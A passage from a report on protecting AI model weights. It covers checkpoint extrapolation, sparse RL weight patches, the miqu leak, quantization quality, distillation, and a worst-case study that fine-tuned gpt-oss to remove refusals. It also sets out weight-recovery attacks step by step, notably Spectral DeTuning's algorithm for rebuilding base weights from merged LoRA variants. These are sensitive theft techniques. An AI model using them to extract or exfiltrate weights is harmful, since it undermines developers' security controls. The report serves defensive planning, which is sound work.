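Zheng and colleagues tried this on models trained on only part of their preference data. With 20% of the data, the model scored 12.9%, and extrapolation raised that to 21.3%, above the 17.3% from full training. With 10% of the data, extrapolation raised the score from 10.4% to 16.3%. But training on 40% of the data and extrapolating gave only 16.6%, and the method could also amplify flaws such as needlessly long answers. *Extrapolation Merging* (2025) describes the choice of checkpoints as an unsolved problem.

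Wei and colleagues used more checkpoints to estimate the direction more reliably. In their method, RELEX, they saved the weights after every training step and subtracted the base model's weights from each checkpoint. For every weight matrix, they found the single direction that accounted for most of the change. Progress along that direction was close to a straight line, so they extended the line to the end of the run. They used the first 15% of the steps for the two smaller models and the first 20% for the largest. The table gives average scores on the six maths benchmarks, with a simpler method that draws a line through two checkpoints for comparison.

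| Base model | Before RL | Line through two checkpoints | RELEX | Full RL run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 19.1 | 28.3 | 30.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 26.2 | 40.3 | 43.0 | 42.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 30.8 | 43.7 | 46.2 | 47.1 |

Two files alone recovered between 79% and 99% of the full run's gain. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) and *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) also predict later models from early RL checkpoints, so the regularity is not limited to one team's experiments.

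The straight-line pattern may occur only in simple training runs. Wei and colleagues trained on one set of maths problems with one kind of reward, where a straight line is more plausible than in a long run in which a lab keeps changing the tasks. The method is also fragile. When they replaced the line with a polynomial curve, the smallest model's score on the main benchmark fell from 70.1% to 0.2% by step 300. The method also recovers only the model's abilities, since the predicted weights differ from the real ones.

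A laboratory gains little by guarding only the last checkpoint of an RL run if it lets the first ones circulate. It should put every checkpoint, from the base model onward, under the same controls.

### Optimizer state

If *g* is the latest gradient for a weight, Adam updates its two running averages, *m* and *v*, at each step like this:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g, \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)g^2$$

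It then moves the weight by roughly the learning rate times *m*/√*v*.

A thief who has the optimizer's averages and the matching checkpoint can continue the run without disruption. With only the weights, he has to start both averages from zero, which can disturb training at first. But the averages depend mostly on recent steps. Tian and colleagues used β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, which average over roughly the last 10 and 20 steps. A common default for β₂ is 0.999, or about 1,000 steps. At their batch size of about 8.4 million tokens, even 1,000 steps come to 8.4 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of the run. A thief who restarts with a low learning rate can therefore rebuild the averages with very little compute.

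The rest of a resumable checkpoint may be more useful to a thief. It often includes the 32-bit copy of the weights, which is more precise than the 16-bit copy the model computes with. It also often includes the current learning rate, the position in the training data and other settings the thief would otherwise have to guess. With the same code, the same data in the same order, and chips that reproduce the arithmetic exactly, the thief could in principle finish the run and get the exact final weights. That would still require paying for the computing, and most thieves would settle for a functional copy.

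Optimizer state needs about the same protection as its checkpoint while the two are stored together. It makes the checkpoint larger, but this does little to prevent theft because a thief can take only the 2 TB of weights.

### Stored updates

A thief avoids the computing altogether if the laboratory has stored the updates. Each training step subtracts an update *g* (here including the learning rate) from the weights, so for any earlier checkpoint θₜ and final weights θ_T,

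$$\theta_T = \theta_t - (g_t + g_{t+1} + \dots + g_{T-1})$$

A thief who has an old checkpoint and every later weight update can add them together to get the final model, apart from small rounding differences. In pre-training this is mostly a theoretical risk, because a full update is about as large as the model and a run has a great many steps.

In reinforcement learning, weight updates can be very small files. Many set-ups train the model on one group of machines and generate its practice answers on another, so the second group needs fresh weights every few steps. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of the 16-bit weights don't change in a single step, because the learning rate is so low that most adjustments disappear in rounding. They sent only the changed values. For a model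 with 7 billion parameters, each patch was about 140 MB instead of 14 GB, and the receiving machines rebuilt the trainer's 16-bit weights bit for bit.

At the same ratio, a patch for the invented model would be about 20 GB instead of 2 TB. An egress limit set to catch the full file would be a hundred times less effective against a patch. A thief who had copied the weights once could keep the copy up to date by stealing only the patches. The copy would still work if the thief missed one. Each patch contains new values, not differences, so a missed patch would leave only about 1% of the weights slightly out of date.

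Anyone who has the patches and a full set of earlier weights can recover the newer weights exactly, but the patches are only scattered numbers on their own. A laboratory that stores or transmits them should give them the same protection as the RL checkpoints and keep them away from accounts that can open an older copy of the weights. The machines that generate the answers hold full working copies of the model anyway, so they need the same controls as the machines that train it.

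### Old checkpoints and daily research

The main objection to this much protection is that most checkpoints are obsolete within weeks and that people need them every day, and both claims are partly true.

A checkpoint's age alone is not enough to decide whether it needs protection. A checkpoint from early in a run is often worse than the best public model, and more old checkpoints fall behind as public models improve. But if the run is long enough, even its early checkpoints may be strong models, and an old checkpoint becomes valuable again if someone obtains the later updates.

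Labs also need access to their checkpoints. After a small training run collapsed, Li and colleagues rescued it by averaging three checkpoints from before the collapse and restarting from the average. Nvidia merged checkpoints throughout its run to track the model's quality. Both tasks mostly use recent checkpoints, which are the most sensitive. But an automated system can do this work inside the secure environment and send out only the scores, so few people need to open the files themselves.

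Researchers who study how a model's abilities develop during training have a better case for direct access, and they usually want the early checkpoints. Some can work with smaller or public models, though those findings may not carry over to the largest models. The laboratory could exempt an early checkpoint from the strictest controls after testing what a thief could make of it. To do this, it would merge the checkpoint with its neighbours or train it briefly at a lower learning rate, fine-tune the result within the 1% budget, and compare it with the best public model, including on dangerous tasks. If the result is no better than the public model, and the later updates are stored where the checkpoint's users can't reach them, strict controls on the checkpoint would slow research without denying a thief much.

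## Fine-tuned variants and adapters

Labs keep making new weight files after a model is finished, and most are variants of that model. A complete variant runs by itself, so a lab can test its capability directly, and that capability is usually close to the original model's. An adapter does nothing without its base model, but someone can combine it with other files to recover the base model's exact weights.

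### Why a variant keeps its parent's abilities

Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them only slightly. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote a 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues, who concluded that fine-tuning "rarely alters the underlying model capabilities". On their account, the model learns a thin "wrapper" around abilities it already has, and a little more training on a suitable task brings back an ability that seemed to have gone. So a variant that a laboratory has tuned only to sort customer emails might do badly on general tests, and a thief could still get much of the parent back out of it. (Deliberately removing dangerous knowledge is a different matter, and a laboratory would have to show that the knowledge doesn't come back.)

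Averaging variants leaves the parent mostly intact too. If a weight matrix of the base model is *W* and two variants have *W* + *M*₁ and *W* + *M*₂ in its place, their average is

$$W + \tfrac{1}{2}M_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}M_2$$

which contains the whole base matrix and half of each change.

A quantized copy stores each weight with fewer bits. In a typical 4-bit scheme, each group of 128 weights shares a step size, and the software rounds each weight to one of 16 multiples of that step. If the step is 0.01, a weight of 0.0337 becomes 0.03. Each weight changes only slightly, and many of the rounding errors cancel because each output adds up thousands of products.

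### Variants that are more dangerous than the released model

Labs train some variants to refuse less, or to be as good as possible at dangerous tasks, so that they can measure what an attacker could achieve. OpenAI did both before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) considered an attacker with good engineers and millions of dollars' worth of computing, who could not train a comparable model from scratch but could do extensive further fine-tuning. They simulated this attacker by training a nearly final checkpoint of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software.

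The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. This needed little adjustment to bring refusals down to almost 0%, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. For biology, they then trained it to answer specialist questions with a web browser, using public and internal question sets. For cybersecurity, they gave it a terminal and 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text.

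The biology training had the larger effect. On one set of open-ended questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it always refused, while the tuned model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. The tuned model was still worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It beat o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" danger threshold, by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the rest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, ran four more tests, and the two models' average scores were about the same.

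The cybersecurity training raised scores on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error, and they stayed below o3's. Most failures occurred because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too soon, rather than because it lacked hacking skill.

According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the tuned versions did not reach "High" in either field. OpenAI released gpt-oss but not the tuned versions.

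Wallace and colleagues point out that their training data was small and their tools were simple, so a real attacker might do better. They also didn't tune the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. The result applies to only one model, from 2025. If a laboratory's released model is already close to a danger threshold, the same training could push a fine-tuned variant past it.

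The tuned biology version of gpt-oss needs more protection than gpt-oss itself, because gpt-oss is public and the tuned version is secret. Anyone can download gpt-oss and try to repeat the work, but a thief who took the tuned version would skip the computing bill and the work of collecting specialist data, some of which required more expertise than a novice has. Most of that version's improvement came from removing refusals and from browsing. Removing refusals was easy, so a stolen variant without refusals saves a competent attacker little money, but it helps the far larger number of people who can run a model but not train one.

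If the parent model is also secret, a variant trained without refusals needs at least the same controls as the final weights, because it has all of the parent's capability and fewer obstacles to misuse. Few employees have a reason to open it, so its access list can be shorter. A lab also shouldn't relax the controls on an ordinary variant just because its safety training is supposed to resist tampering. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) tested six defences of that kind on four open models and found that continued training overcame their resistance in most cases.

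### What quantization costs in quality

At 8 bits per weight, the loss of accuracy is hard to measure. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (Kadvani, Faujdar and Tallam, 2026) collects public measurements for models with 9 to 20 billion parameters. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, no 8-bit copy lost more than 0.77 percentage points, about twice the sampling error of a single run. The standard 4-bit integer copies lost between 0.43 and 1.43 points on MMLU, and two of them lost about 4 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Quantizing to 4 bits shrank a 14-billion-parameter model from about 28 GB to 10 GB.

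Larger models seem to do no worse. *"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024) covers the Llama 3.1 family, up to 405 billion parameters. It reports that one 8-bit format was essentially lossless, another lost 1–3% per task on average, and 4-bit weights performed about as well as the second 8-bit format. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that none of five smaller models dropped more than 3.1 points, but notes that a steady score can hide changes in how a model fails.

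Quality collapses somewhere below 4 bits, at least for small models. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026) gives these scores for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Bits per weight | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 63.4% | 56.8% |
| 4 | 61.4% | 51.3% |
| 3 | 49.1% | 10.2% |
| 2 | 24.2% | 1.0% |

MMLU questions have four options, so the 2-bit copy does no better than guessing.

The limit depends on the model's size and on how well the software rounds. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026) tested models that reason at length before they answer in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*. At 3 bits, the best of three methods lowered a 30-billion-parameter model's average score across six reasoning benchmarks by only 0.1 points, and the worst lowered it by 10.4. A 4-billion-parameter model lost between 5.4 and 26.8 points. The 26.8-point loss is too large to be chance, but a difference of a point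 or two may be, because most benchmarks had only 100 questions.

Lian and colleagues also found that quantized models often reason for longer before reaching the same answer. At 4 bits, the 30-billion-parameter model produced between 4% and 14% more reasoning text with the three better methods, and 43% more with plain rounding. This would make the model slightly more expensive for a thief to run, a minor drawback given that the file is a quarter of the size.

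A 4-bit copy of a model performs about as well as the 16-bit original, so a thief has little reason to want the exact 16-bit weights. Nobody can compute those from the copy alone, because rounding has destroyed the remaining digits. A lab should protect 4-bit and 8-bit copies with the same controls as the weights they came from. A 2-bit copy that fails every test might need less protection, but only if it still fails after a small amount of further training to repair it.

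### The miqu leak

A quantized variant has leaked from one AI company through a customer. VentureBeat reported that on about January 28, 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a 70-billion-parameter model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. A link appeared on the message board 4chan the same day. People noticed that the model took prompts in the format used by Mistral, a French AI company, and guessed that "miqu" stood for "Mistral quantized".

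According to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*, the model matched or beat Mixtral, which was Mistral's best open model at the time, on most early informal tests. On one benchmark, it beat every language model except GPT-4.

In a post that Dataconomy (2024) dates to January 31, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked copy of an old model, which Mistral had "distributed quite openly". Mistral had made the model by retraining Meta's Llama 2 to start working with a few customers quickly. The company did not demand that Hugging Face remove the files. Mensch only suggested that the person who posted them "might consider attribution".

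Mistral could joke about the leak because it had better models by then. If the same employee had leaked a copy of its best current model, the company would have lost nearly everything that strict controls on the original weights were supposed to protect. Second-party approval and egress limits inside a laboratory don't protect a copy on a customer's computer. A watermark might help a company identify which customer leaked a file, but the watermark on this file did not stop anyone from downloading it.

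Others soon posted an "unquantized" version of miqu. Converting the file back to 16 bits cannot restore the precision lost in quantization, but it makes the model easier to fine-tune and to merge with other models. The leaked file was therefore a starting point for new variants as well as a working model.

### What an adapter contains

A low-rank adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, to a base matrix *W*. Its rank is the number of columns in *B*, which equals the number of rows in *A*. At rank 16, the adapter for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix contains 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million in *W*. The share shrinks as the matrices get wider, and for the invented model it was 0.2%.

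Engineers often add *BA* into the weights permanently, which makes a complete variant that runs as fast as the base model. They call this merging the adapter, although it has nothing to do with averaging several models. It gives a laboratory three related objects, and anyone who has two of them can compute the third:

$$W' = W + BA \qquad W = W' - BA \qquad BA = W' - W$$

A folder that holds a merged variant and its adapter also holds the base model, apart from small rounding differences, even if nobody saved the base model there. Someone with the base model and the merged variant can get the adapter by subtraction. They can't tell which *B* and *A* matrices the laboratory used, since many pairs have the same product, but only the product affects the model.

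The same subtraction works for full fine-tuning, where every weight may change. The difference is then a file as large as the model.

### Recovering the base model from merged variants

A thief who has several merged variants of the same base model may be able to recover the base model's weights. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) describes a method for doing this, called Spectral DeTuning, that doesn't require the adapters, the training data, or running the model.

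The method relies on rank, which counts the independent directions that a matrix uses. A large weight matrix may use thousands of directions, but a rank-16 adapter uses at most 16. For each weight matrix, every merged variant is therefore the same unknown base plus a simple remainder of its own:

$$W'_i = W + M_i, \qquad \text{rank}(M_i) \le r$$

The attacker looks for the one shared matrix *W* and the set of low-rank remainders that fit all *n* variants as closely as possible, by minimising

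$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert W'_i - (W + M_i) \rVert^2$$

which is the sum of the squared errors over every entry. Finding all the unknowns at once is hard, but each half of the problem has a direct solution if the other half stays fixed:

1. Average the *n* variants and use the result as a first guess at *W*.
2. Subtract the guess from each variant and keep only the *r* strongest directions of what is left. This is the current estimate of that variant's remainder, *M*ᵢ. A standard calculation called the singular value decomposition finds it in one step.
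3. Subtract each remainder from its own variant and average the results. This is the new guess at *W*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops changing.

Neither step can make the fit worse, so the error keeps falling or levels off. Horwitz and colleagues found that the attack works better if it starts with rank 1 and raises the rank only when progress stalls. In one experiment, this increased the share of layers that reached very high precision from under 40% to over 95%. The attacker can work out *r* from the ranks of the differences between variants. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the whole attack took less than five minutes on a cluster of old desktop graphics cards.

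### Why two variants are not enough

With two variants, the attacker can subtract one from the other and cancel the base:

$$W'_1 - W'_2 = M_1 - M_2$$

The difficulty is telling which part of the difference came from which adapter. Suppose both adapters have rank 1, and the difference is zero except for a 3 and a 5 on its diagonal. The first adapter may have added the 3 and the second subtracted the 5, or the first may have added the 5 and the second subtracted the 3. Both explanations fit exactly but imply different base models, and infinitely many mixtures also fit. In general, the possible splits leave 2*r*² numbers undetermined, which is 512 for each weight matrix at rank 16.

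With a third variant, the attacker can test a candidate base. Suppose the candidate is wrong, and *E* is the true base minus the candidate. *E* uses only directions from the first two adapters. Subtracting the candidate from the third variant leaves a remainder of *M*₃ + *E*. If the third adapter uses directions that the first two don't, nothing in *M*₃ cancels *E*, so the remainder has a rank above *r* and the attacker can reject the candidate.

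In exact arithmetic, three variants with unrelated adapters would be enough. But real adapters often share directions, especially if a lab trained them on similar data, and the algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best fit. The experiments used between 5 and 12 variants.

### Results and limits of the attack

Horwitz and colleagues tried the method on an image classifier (a Vision Transformer, or ViT), an image generator (Stable Diffusion 1.5) and a language model (Mistral 7B). The table gives the mean squared error per weight, averaged across layers on a logarithmic scale. The third column compares the true base with an ordinary fine-tuned variant, and the last column compares the true base with the recovered one.

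| Model | Variants used | Error of one variant | Error after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 5 | 10<sup>−4.6</sup> | 10<sup>−15.9</sup> |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | 10<sup>−6.9</sup> | 10<sup>−17.8</sup> |
| Mistral 7B, trained on example answers | 12 | 10<sup>−8.7</sup> | 10<sup>−16.5</sup> |
| Mistral 7B, then trained on preferences | 8 | 10<sup>−9.9</sup> | 10<sup>−22.1</sup> |

A mean squared error of 10<sup>−16</sup> corresponds to a typical error of 10<sup>−8</sup> in a weight, which usually disappears when the weight is stored at 16 bits. The recovery is therefore close to exact, though the logarithmic average can hide a few badly recovered layers. The recovered Stable Diffusion model produced images almost indistinguishable from the base model's, and the recovered Mistral model produced text very similar to its base model's. The Stable Diffusion adapters came from a public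 website where users share them, so the attack doesn't depend on adapters made for the experiment.

Simply averaging the variants barely helped, because adapters trained for similar purposes change the weights in similar directions and the average keeps the changes they share. For Mistral after the first stage of fine-tuning, averaging reduced the error only from 10<sup>−8.7</sup> to 10<sup>−9.3</sup>.

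The attack works only on low-rank tuning. Full fine-tuning can change the weights in every direction, and Horwitz and colleagues expect it to be the hardest case. Recovery can also fail at higher ranks. With five ViT variants, the error was about 10<sup>−15.6</sup> at rank 8, but in one set of runs it rose to 10<sup>−4.8</sup> at rank 32, hardly better than not running the attack. A frontier model's matrices are much wider than ViT's, so rank 32 would be a smaller fraction of their full rank and might be easier to separate. The experiments stopped at 7 billion parameters, so nobody should assume that a larger model is safe because of its size.

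A thief who has stolen eight merged variants of a frontier model already has eight working frontier models, so recovering the base model adds less than the theft itself. The thief would gain a model from before that stage of fine-tuning, possibly with no refusals, and the exact base weights, which fit any adapter made for them. Recovery is a larger danger to a laboratory that guards its base model strictly but gives merged variants to customers, or lets many employees open them because each has a narrow purpose. Such a laboratory should track how many variants of the same base any one person or company can collect.

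### Defences since 2024

In 2024, Horwitz and colleagues knew of no defence. Ahn, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *LoREnc*, propose one for models that run on users' phones. Before shipping the base model, the developer removes the few strongest directions, *L*, from each weight matrix *W* and hides them in the adapters. The phone gets *W* − *L* and the adapter supplies *L* + *BA*, so the sum is still *W* + *BA*. Part of each adapter stays in secure hardware as a key.

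Without the key, the base model produces nonsense. In tests on Stable Diffusion, Spectral DeTuning also failed against this defense, even with many fine-tuned variants, because *L* appears in every adapter and in none of the base weights on the phone. The defense added less than 1% to the computation.

The defence looks weaker against further training. Ahn and colleagues fine-tuned the damaged Stable Diffusion on 100,000 images for a single pass and describe the result as far below the original. But its score for matching images to prompts rose from 0.118 to 0.231, compared with 0.267 for the original, so one pass recovered about three-quarters of the lost score. An attacker could train for longer. Ahn and colleagues claim practical resistance rather than the kind of proof that encryption offers.

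*LoREnc* also changes which files are sensitive. Its adapter and key together contain the most important part of the base model, whereas an ordinary adapter contains none of it. A laboratory that used this scheme would have to guard both as carefully as the base. For variants that it has to hand over, full fine-tuning is a simpler precaution against this attack, because it leaves no low-rank remainder to find. Full fine-tuning requires more computing, though, and each variant is still a complete model that someone could leak.

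### What an adapter reveals about its training data

An adapter records the changes made by one round of fine-tuning, which may have used a customer's private documents. In *Dataset Size Recovery from LoRA Weights*, Salama, Kahana and colleagues (2024) showed that an adapter's weights can be used to estimate how much data it was trained on. They trained over 2,000 Stable Diffusion adapters on known numbers of images and measured the strength of each direction in each layer. Adapters trained on fewer images had stronger directions, probably because the model memorises a few images quickly. To estimate the dataset size for a new adapter, they matched each of its layers to the most similar known example and took the most common answer across layers.

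| Possible numbers of images | Correct answers | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 | 69% | 0.36 images |
| 1, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 | 86% | 1.5 images |
| 1, 50, 100, 500 or 1,000 | 92% | 42 images |

In each test, the method only had to choose the number of training images from a short list, and the adapters came from the same training recipe as the examples it used for comparison. The method needs examples made by fine-tuning the base model, so an attacker who has only the adapter can't use it. Knowing the number of images also does little harm on its own. Salama and colleagues see it mainly as a help to other attacks, which try to reconstruct training images and otherwise lack a clear stopping point.

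The purpose of the training may be more sensitive than the amount of data, because a rival or foreign government might want to know what a lab has trained its model to do for a particular client. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) uses the same kind of measurement to identify which training objective produced an adapter. It cites earlier work in which the strongest directions of a weight change corresponded to newly learned behaviour.

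Another possible attack is membership inference, which tests whether a particular document was in the training data. The usual test looks for unusually low loss on the document, since models predict text better when they have trained on it. An attacker who has an adapter could compare the loss on a document with and without the adapter attached. That comparison also requires the base model, so a leak of the base model would make old adapters usable and expose private data in them.

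Attackers who can interfere with training have a more direct route to private data. *MineGrad* (2026) describes how an adversary who tampers with the base model and the adapter modules can recover this data from the gradients that fine-tuning produces. The attack does not work on a finished adapter in storage. Laboratories therefore have reason to protect any gradients they save and, before fine-tuning a base model on customers' data, to check that nobody has altered it.

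### Moving an adapter to another base model

Thieves generally can't use a stolen adapter with other public models, so keeping the base model secret helps protect the adapter too. The adapter's matrices have to match the shape of the model's, which rules out most other models. Even when the shapes match, models from separate training runs use corresponding neurons for different things, so an adapter that improves legal language in one would change something arbitrary in another.

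An adapter should still mostly work if someone quantizes its base model or fine-tunes it a little more, because the weights stay in the same order and near their old values. Someone who steals an adapter therefore needs only a close relative of its base to use it, such as a leaked 4-bit copy or last month's variant.

Someone who has both an adapter and its base model can transfer the adapter's effects to an unrelated model by distillation, using the tuned model as the teacher. A thief who has only the adapter can't do this, because the adapter can't produce any answers without its base.

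### When an adapter can have looser controls than its base

An adapter can sit in a lower tier than its base model if the base is secret, the people who can open the adapter can't open the base or a closely related model, and the adapter's training data and purpose aren't sensitive. Most adapters that researchers make for quick experiments meet these conditions, or could if the lab set its permissions sensibly. The lab should store these adapters separately from the merged variants made from them.

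A leak of the base model makes a stolen adapter more useful to a thief. In the invented example, the leak raised the adapter's saving from 0 to 0.99. The laboratory can move its adapters to a stricter tier the same day, but that does not protect copies already stolen. A thief may have copied an adapter from a poorly controlled server a year earlier and kept it in case the base model leaked.

When a laboratory first stores an adapter, it has to consider what the file would be worth if the base model leaked later. The effort needed to train a replacement is a reasonable guide. If an adapter took one researcher an afternoon, a thief with the base model could make something similar almost as quickly, so strict controls would gain the laboratory very little. If it contains months of reinforcement learning or the results of a worst-case misuse study, the laboratory should guard it like the base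 model from the first day. It should do the same for every private adapter of a base model it intends to publish, because publication will give outsiders the weights they need to use the adapter.

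## Distilled students and the stored outputs that train them

A distilled student usually contains none of its teacher's weights, so a thief can't recover them from it by subtraction, as he can recover a base model by subtracting an adapter from a merged variant. But the student may have much of the teacher's ability, and so may any other model a thief trains on the teacher's stored outputs that trained it.

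### Three ways to distil a model

The simplest method trains the student only on the text of the teacher's answers, as if people had written it. At each position, the student learns which token the teacher chose but nothing about the alternatives. If the answers include the teacher's reasoning, the student learns to write out similar steps. The student can have any architecture and vocabulary, and once the text exists, training no longer requires the teacher.

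A richer method uses the teacher's probability scores. Suppose the teacher continues "The capital of Australia is" with a probability of 0.95 for "Canberra", 0.03 for "Sydney" and almost nothing for "banana". The text records only "Canberra", but the scores also show that "Sydney" is a far more natural mistake than "banana". The student adjusts its weights to minimise

$$-\sum_a p_T(a)\,\log q_S(a)$$

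where *p*<sub>T</sub>(*a*) is the probability that the teacher gives to token *a* and *q*<sub>S</sub>(*a*) is the student's. The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are the same.

Both methods have a weakness. The student practises on text that somebody else wrote, which rarely contains the student's own kinds of mistake, so it doesn't learn to recover from them. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores them. *Agentic Large Language Models* compares this to reinforcement learning with the teacher supplying the reward. In the cheapest version, which *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the most common, the teacher scores only the token *y* that the student wrote, and the reward is in effect

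$$\log p_T(y) - \log q_S(y)$$

If the student gives a wrong step a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the reward is about −3.9, and training makes that step less likely. Other versions compare several candidate tokens at each position. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) uses the student's 16 most likely tokens, on continuations of up to 512 tokens.

On-policy distillation normally keeps the teacher running throughout training to score the student's answers, which change as it learns, but this may be unnecessary. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) compared fresh answers with a fixed set across a range of teacher–student pairs, and found that constantly generating new answers often didn't help and could do harm when the two models were poorly matched. If the answers are fixed, a laboratory can also compute the teacher's scores once and save them. Someone could then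 train a student on the saved file without the teacher, though the file would suit a student similar to the one that wrote the answers.

The methods produce files of very different sizes. The figures below are calculated for ten billion tokens, a vocabulary of 100,000, two bytes per score and four bytes per token.

| What the laboratory stores | Bytes per token | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text | 4 | 40 GB |
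| Teacher's scores for the whole vocabulary | 200,000 | 2,000 TB |
| Teacher's scores for 16 tokens | 96 | 1 TB |
| Student's attempts, with one teacher score per token | 6 | 60 GB |

Few laboratories would keep the 2,000 TB. They are more likely to keep the shortened list of scores, which is about as large as the invented model's weights. An egress limit designed for the weights would therefore catch the list, but it would do little to protect the text. An attacker can also sometimes compute part of the teacher's weights from scores, but not from text.

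### How close a student comes to its teacher

The most systematic evidence comes from Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula for the student's loss. With one complicated factor shortened to *g*, it is

$$L_S = L_T + g\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

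*L*<sub>S</sub> and *L*<sub>T</sub> are the losses of student and teacher, *N*<sub>S</sub> is the student's number of parameters, and *D*<sub>S</sub> is the number of tokens it trains on. *A*, *B* and the exponents are fitted constants, and *g* depends on how strong a learner the teacher is compared with the student. The bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer, so a large enough student with enough data ends up at the teacher's loss. The formula matched the measured losses to within about 1%, including for models stronger than those in the fit. (It isn't perfect. The second term is always positive, yet in some of the experiments a student beat its teacher.)

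Busbridge and colleagues found that students got worse once their teachers improved beyond a certain point, because the teacher's predictions became too hard to imitate. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a similar effect in which small students did better when trained on short reasoning from smaller teachers than on long reasoning. A frontier model's outputs may therefore be worth less to someone training a tiny model than to a rival training a large one.

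With enough data, ordinary training always caught up with distillation. A developer who has no teacher and wants only one student would waste money by training a teacher first. But a thief doesn't pay to train the teacher, and if he has the stored scores, he doesn't pay to run it either. In the formula that Busbridge and colleagues use, training the student on a token takes three times as much computing as running the student on it, and the teacher also has to run once per token. For the invented trillion-parameter teacher and a 50-billion-parameter student, that is roughly 150 units of computing for the student and 1,000 for the teacher, so the stored scores would eliminate 87% of the total.

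These experiments measured loss on English web text, with models far smaller than today's best, so they provide little evidence about the gap in mathematics, programming or weapons-related biology. Published results on distillation in pre-training are also mixed. Busbridge and colleagues cite several model families that it improved, including Google's Gemma, and a 2024 study in which it made models worse.

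The best-known student models for reasoning come from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. It trained a reasoning model called R1 largely by reinforcement learning, then distilled it into several smaller models and published them. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), these students did better than the original instruction-tuned versions of the same small models. That comparison measures how much distillation improved the small models, not how far they still trailed R1.

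The remaining gap is likely to vary by task, because a student mostly practises what the stored outputs cover. R1-Zero, the predecessor of DeepSeek's R1, gives some idea of how uneven a model can be. DeepSeek rewarded it only for correct and properly formatted answers to reasoning problems, and it scored well above the average human competitor on AIME, an American mathematics competition, but was weak at writing and general questions. A student trained only on R1-Zero's solutions to mathematical problems would probably be at least as uneven, and an average over many benchmarks would hide both its strength and its weaknesses.

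### The student's own capability or its parent's

There is a good case for basing a student's protection on what the student itself can do. It is a different network from its teacher, stealing it doesn't give a thief an exact copy of the teacher, and it may be much weaker. For example, a lab might distil a frontier model into a small one that sorts support tickets. If the small model inherited the frontier model's controls, its engineers would need a colleague's approval several times a day, even though a thief could download a comparable model for free.

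The opposing argument is that a student is unusually easy to steal and use. At 50 GB, the hypothetical student fits in the memory of a single 80 GB chip, whereas the teacher needs more than a dozen. A thief can train the student further for a fraction of what training the teacher would cost, and can run it many times on the same problem. R1-Zero scored 77.9% on the 2024 AIME problems with single answers and 86.7% when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers. A student one-twentieth of the teacher's size costs roughly one-twentieth as much per token, so 16 attempts by the student cost less than one by the teacher. A lab that tests its students only on single attempts will therefore underestimate what they can do.

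The subject of the training data is a poor guide to what the student can do. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, in the company's own research, a model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the training exchanges contained little about either. Anthropic attributes this to the student acquiring general reasoning ability, which is useful almost everywhere. The company gave no figures for the effect, and it has a commercial interest in discouraging distillation by rivals. Still, the claim fits what is known about fine-tuning, which often brings out abilities a model already has. Anthropic also says its safeguards don't carry over to a student that someone else trains.

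On balance, the student's own capability is the better basis for its tier, provided that the laboratory measures it properly. That means fine-tuning the student within the 1% budget, allowing it repeated attempts, and testing it on dangerous tasks whatever its intended job is. Until those tests are complete, the parent's tier is the sensible default. A student that turns out no better than the best public model needs little protection against theft, however secret its teacher. But if it nearly matches its teacher in one dangerous field, it needs the teacher's controls even if it is hopeless at everything else. Because the file is so small, those controls should lean on second-party approval more than on egress limits. (Whether the legal duties attached to the parent extend to the student is a separate question.)

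### Traits that pass through unrelated data

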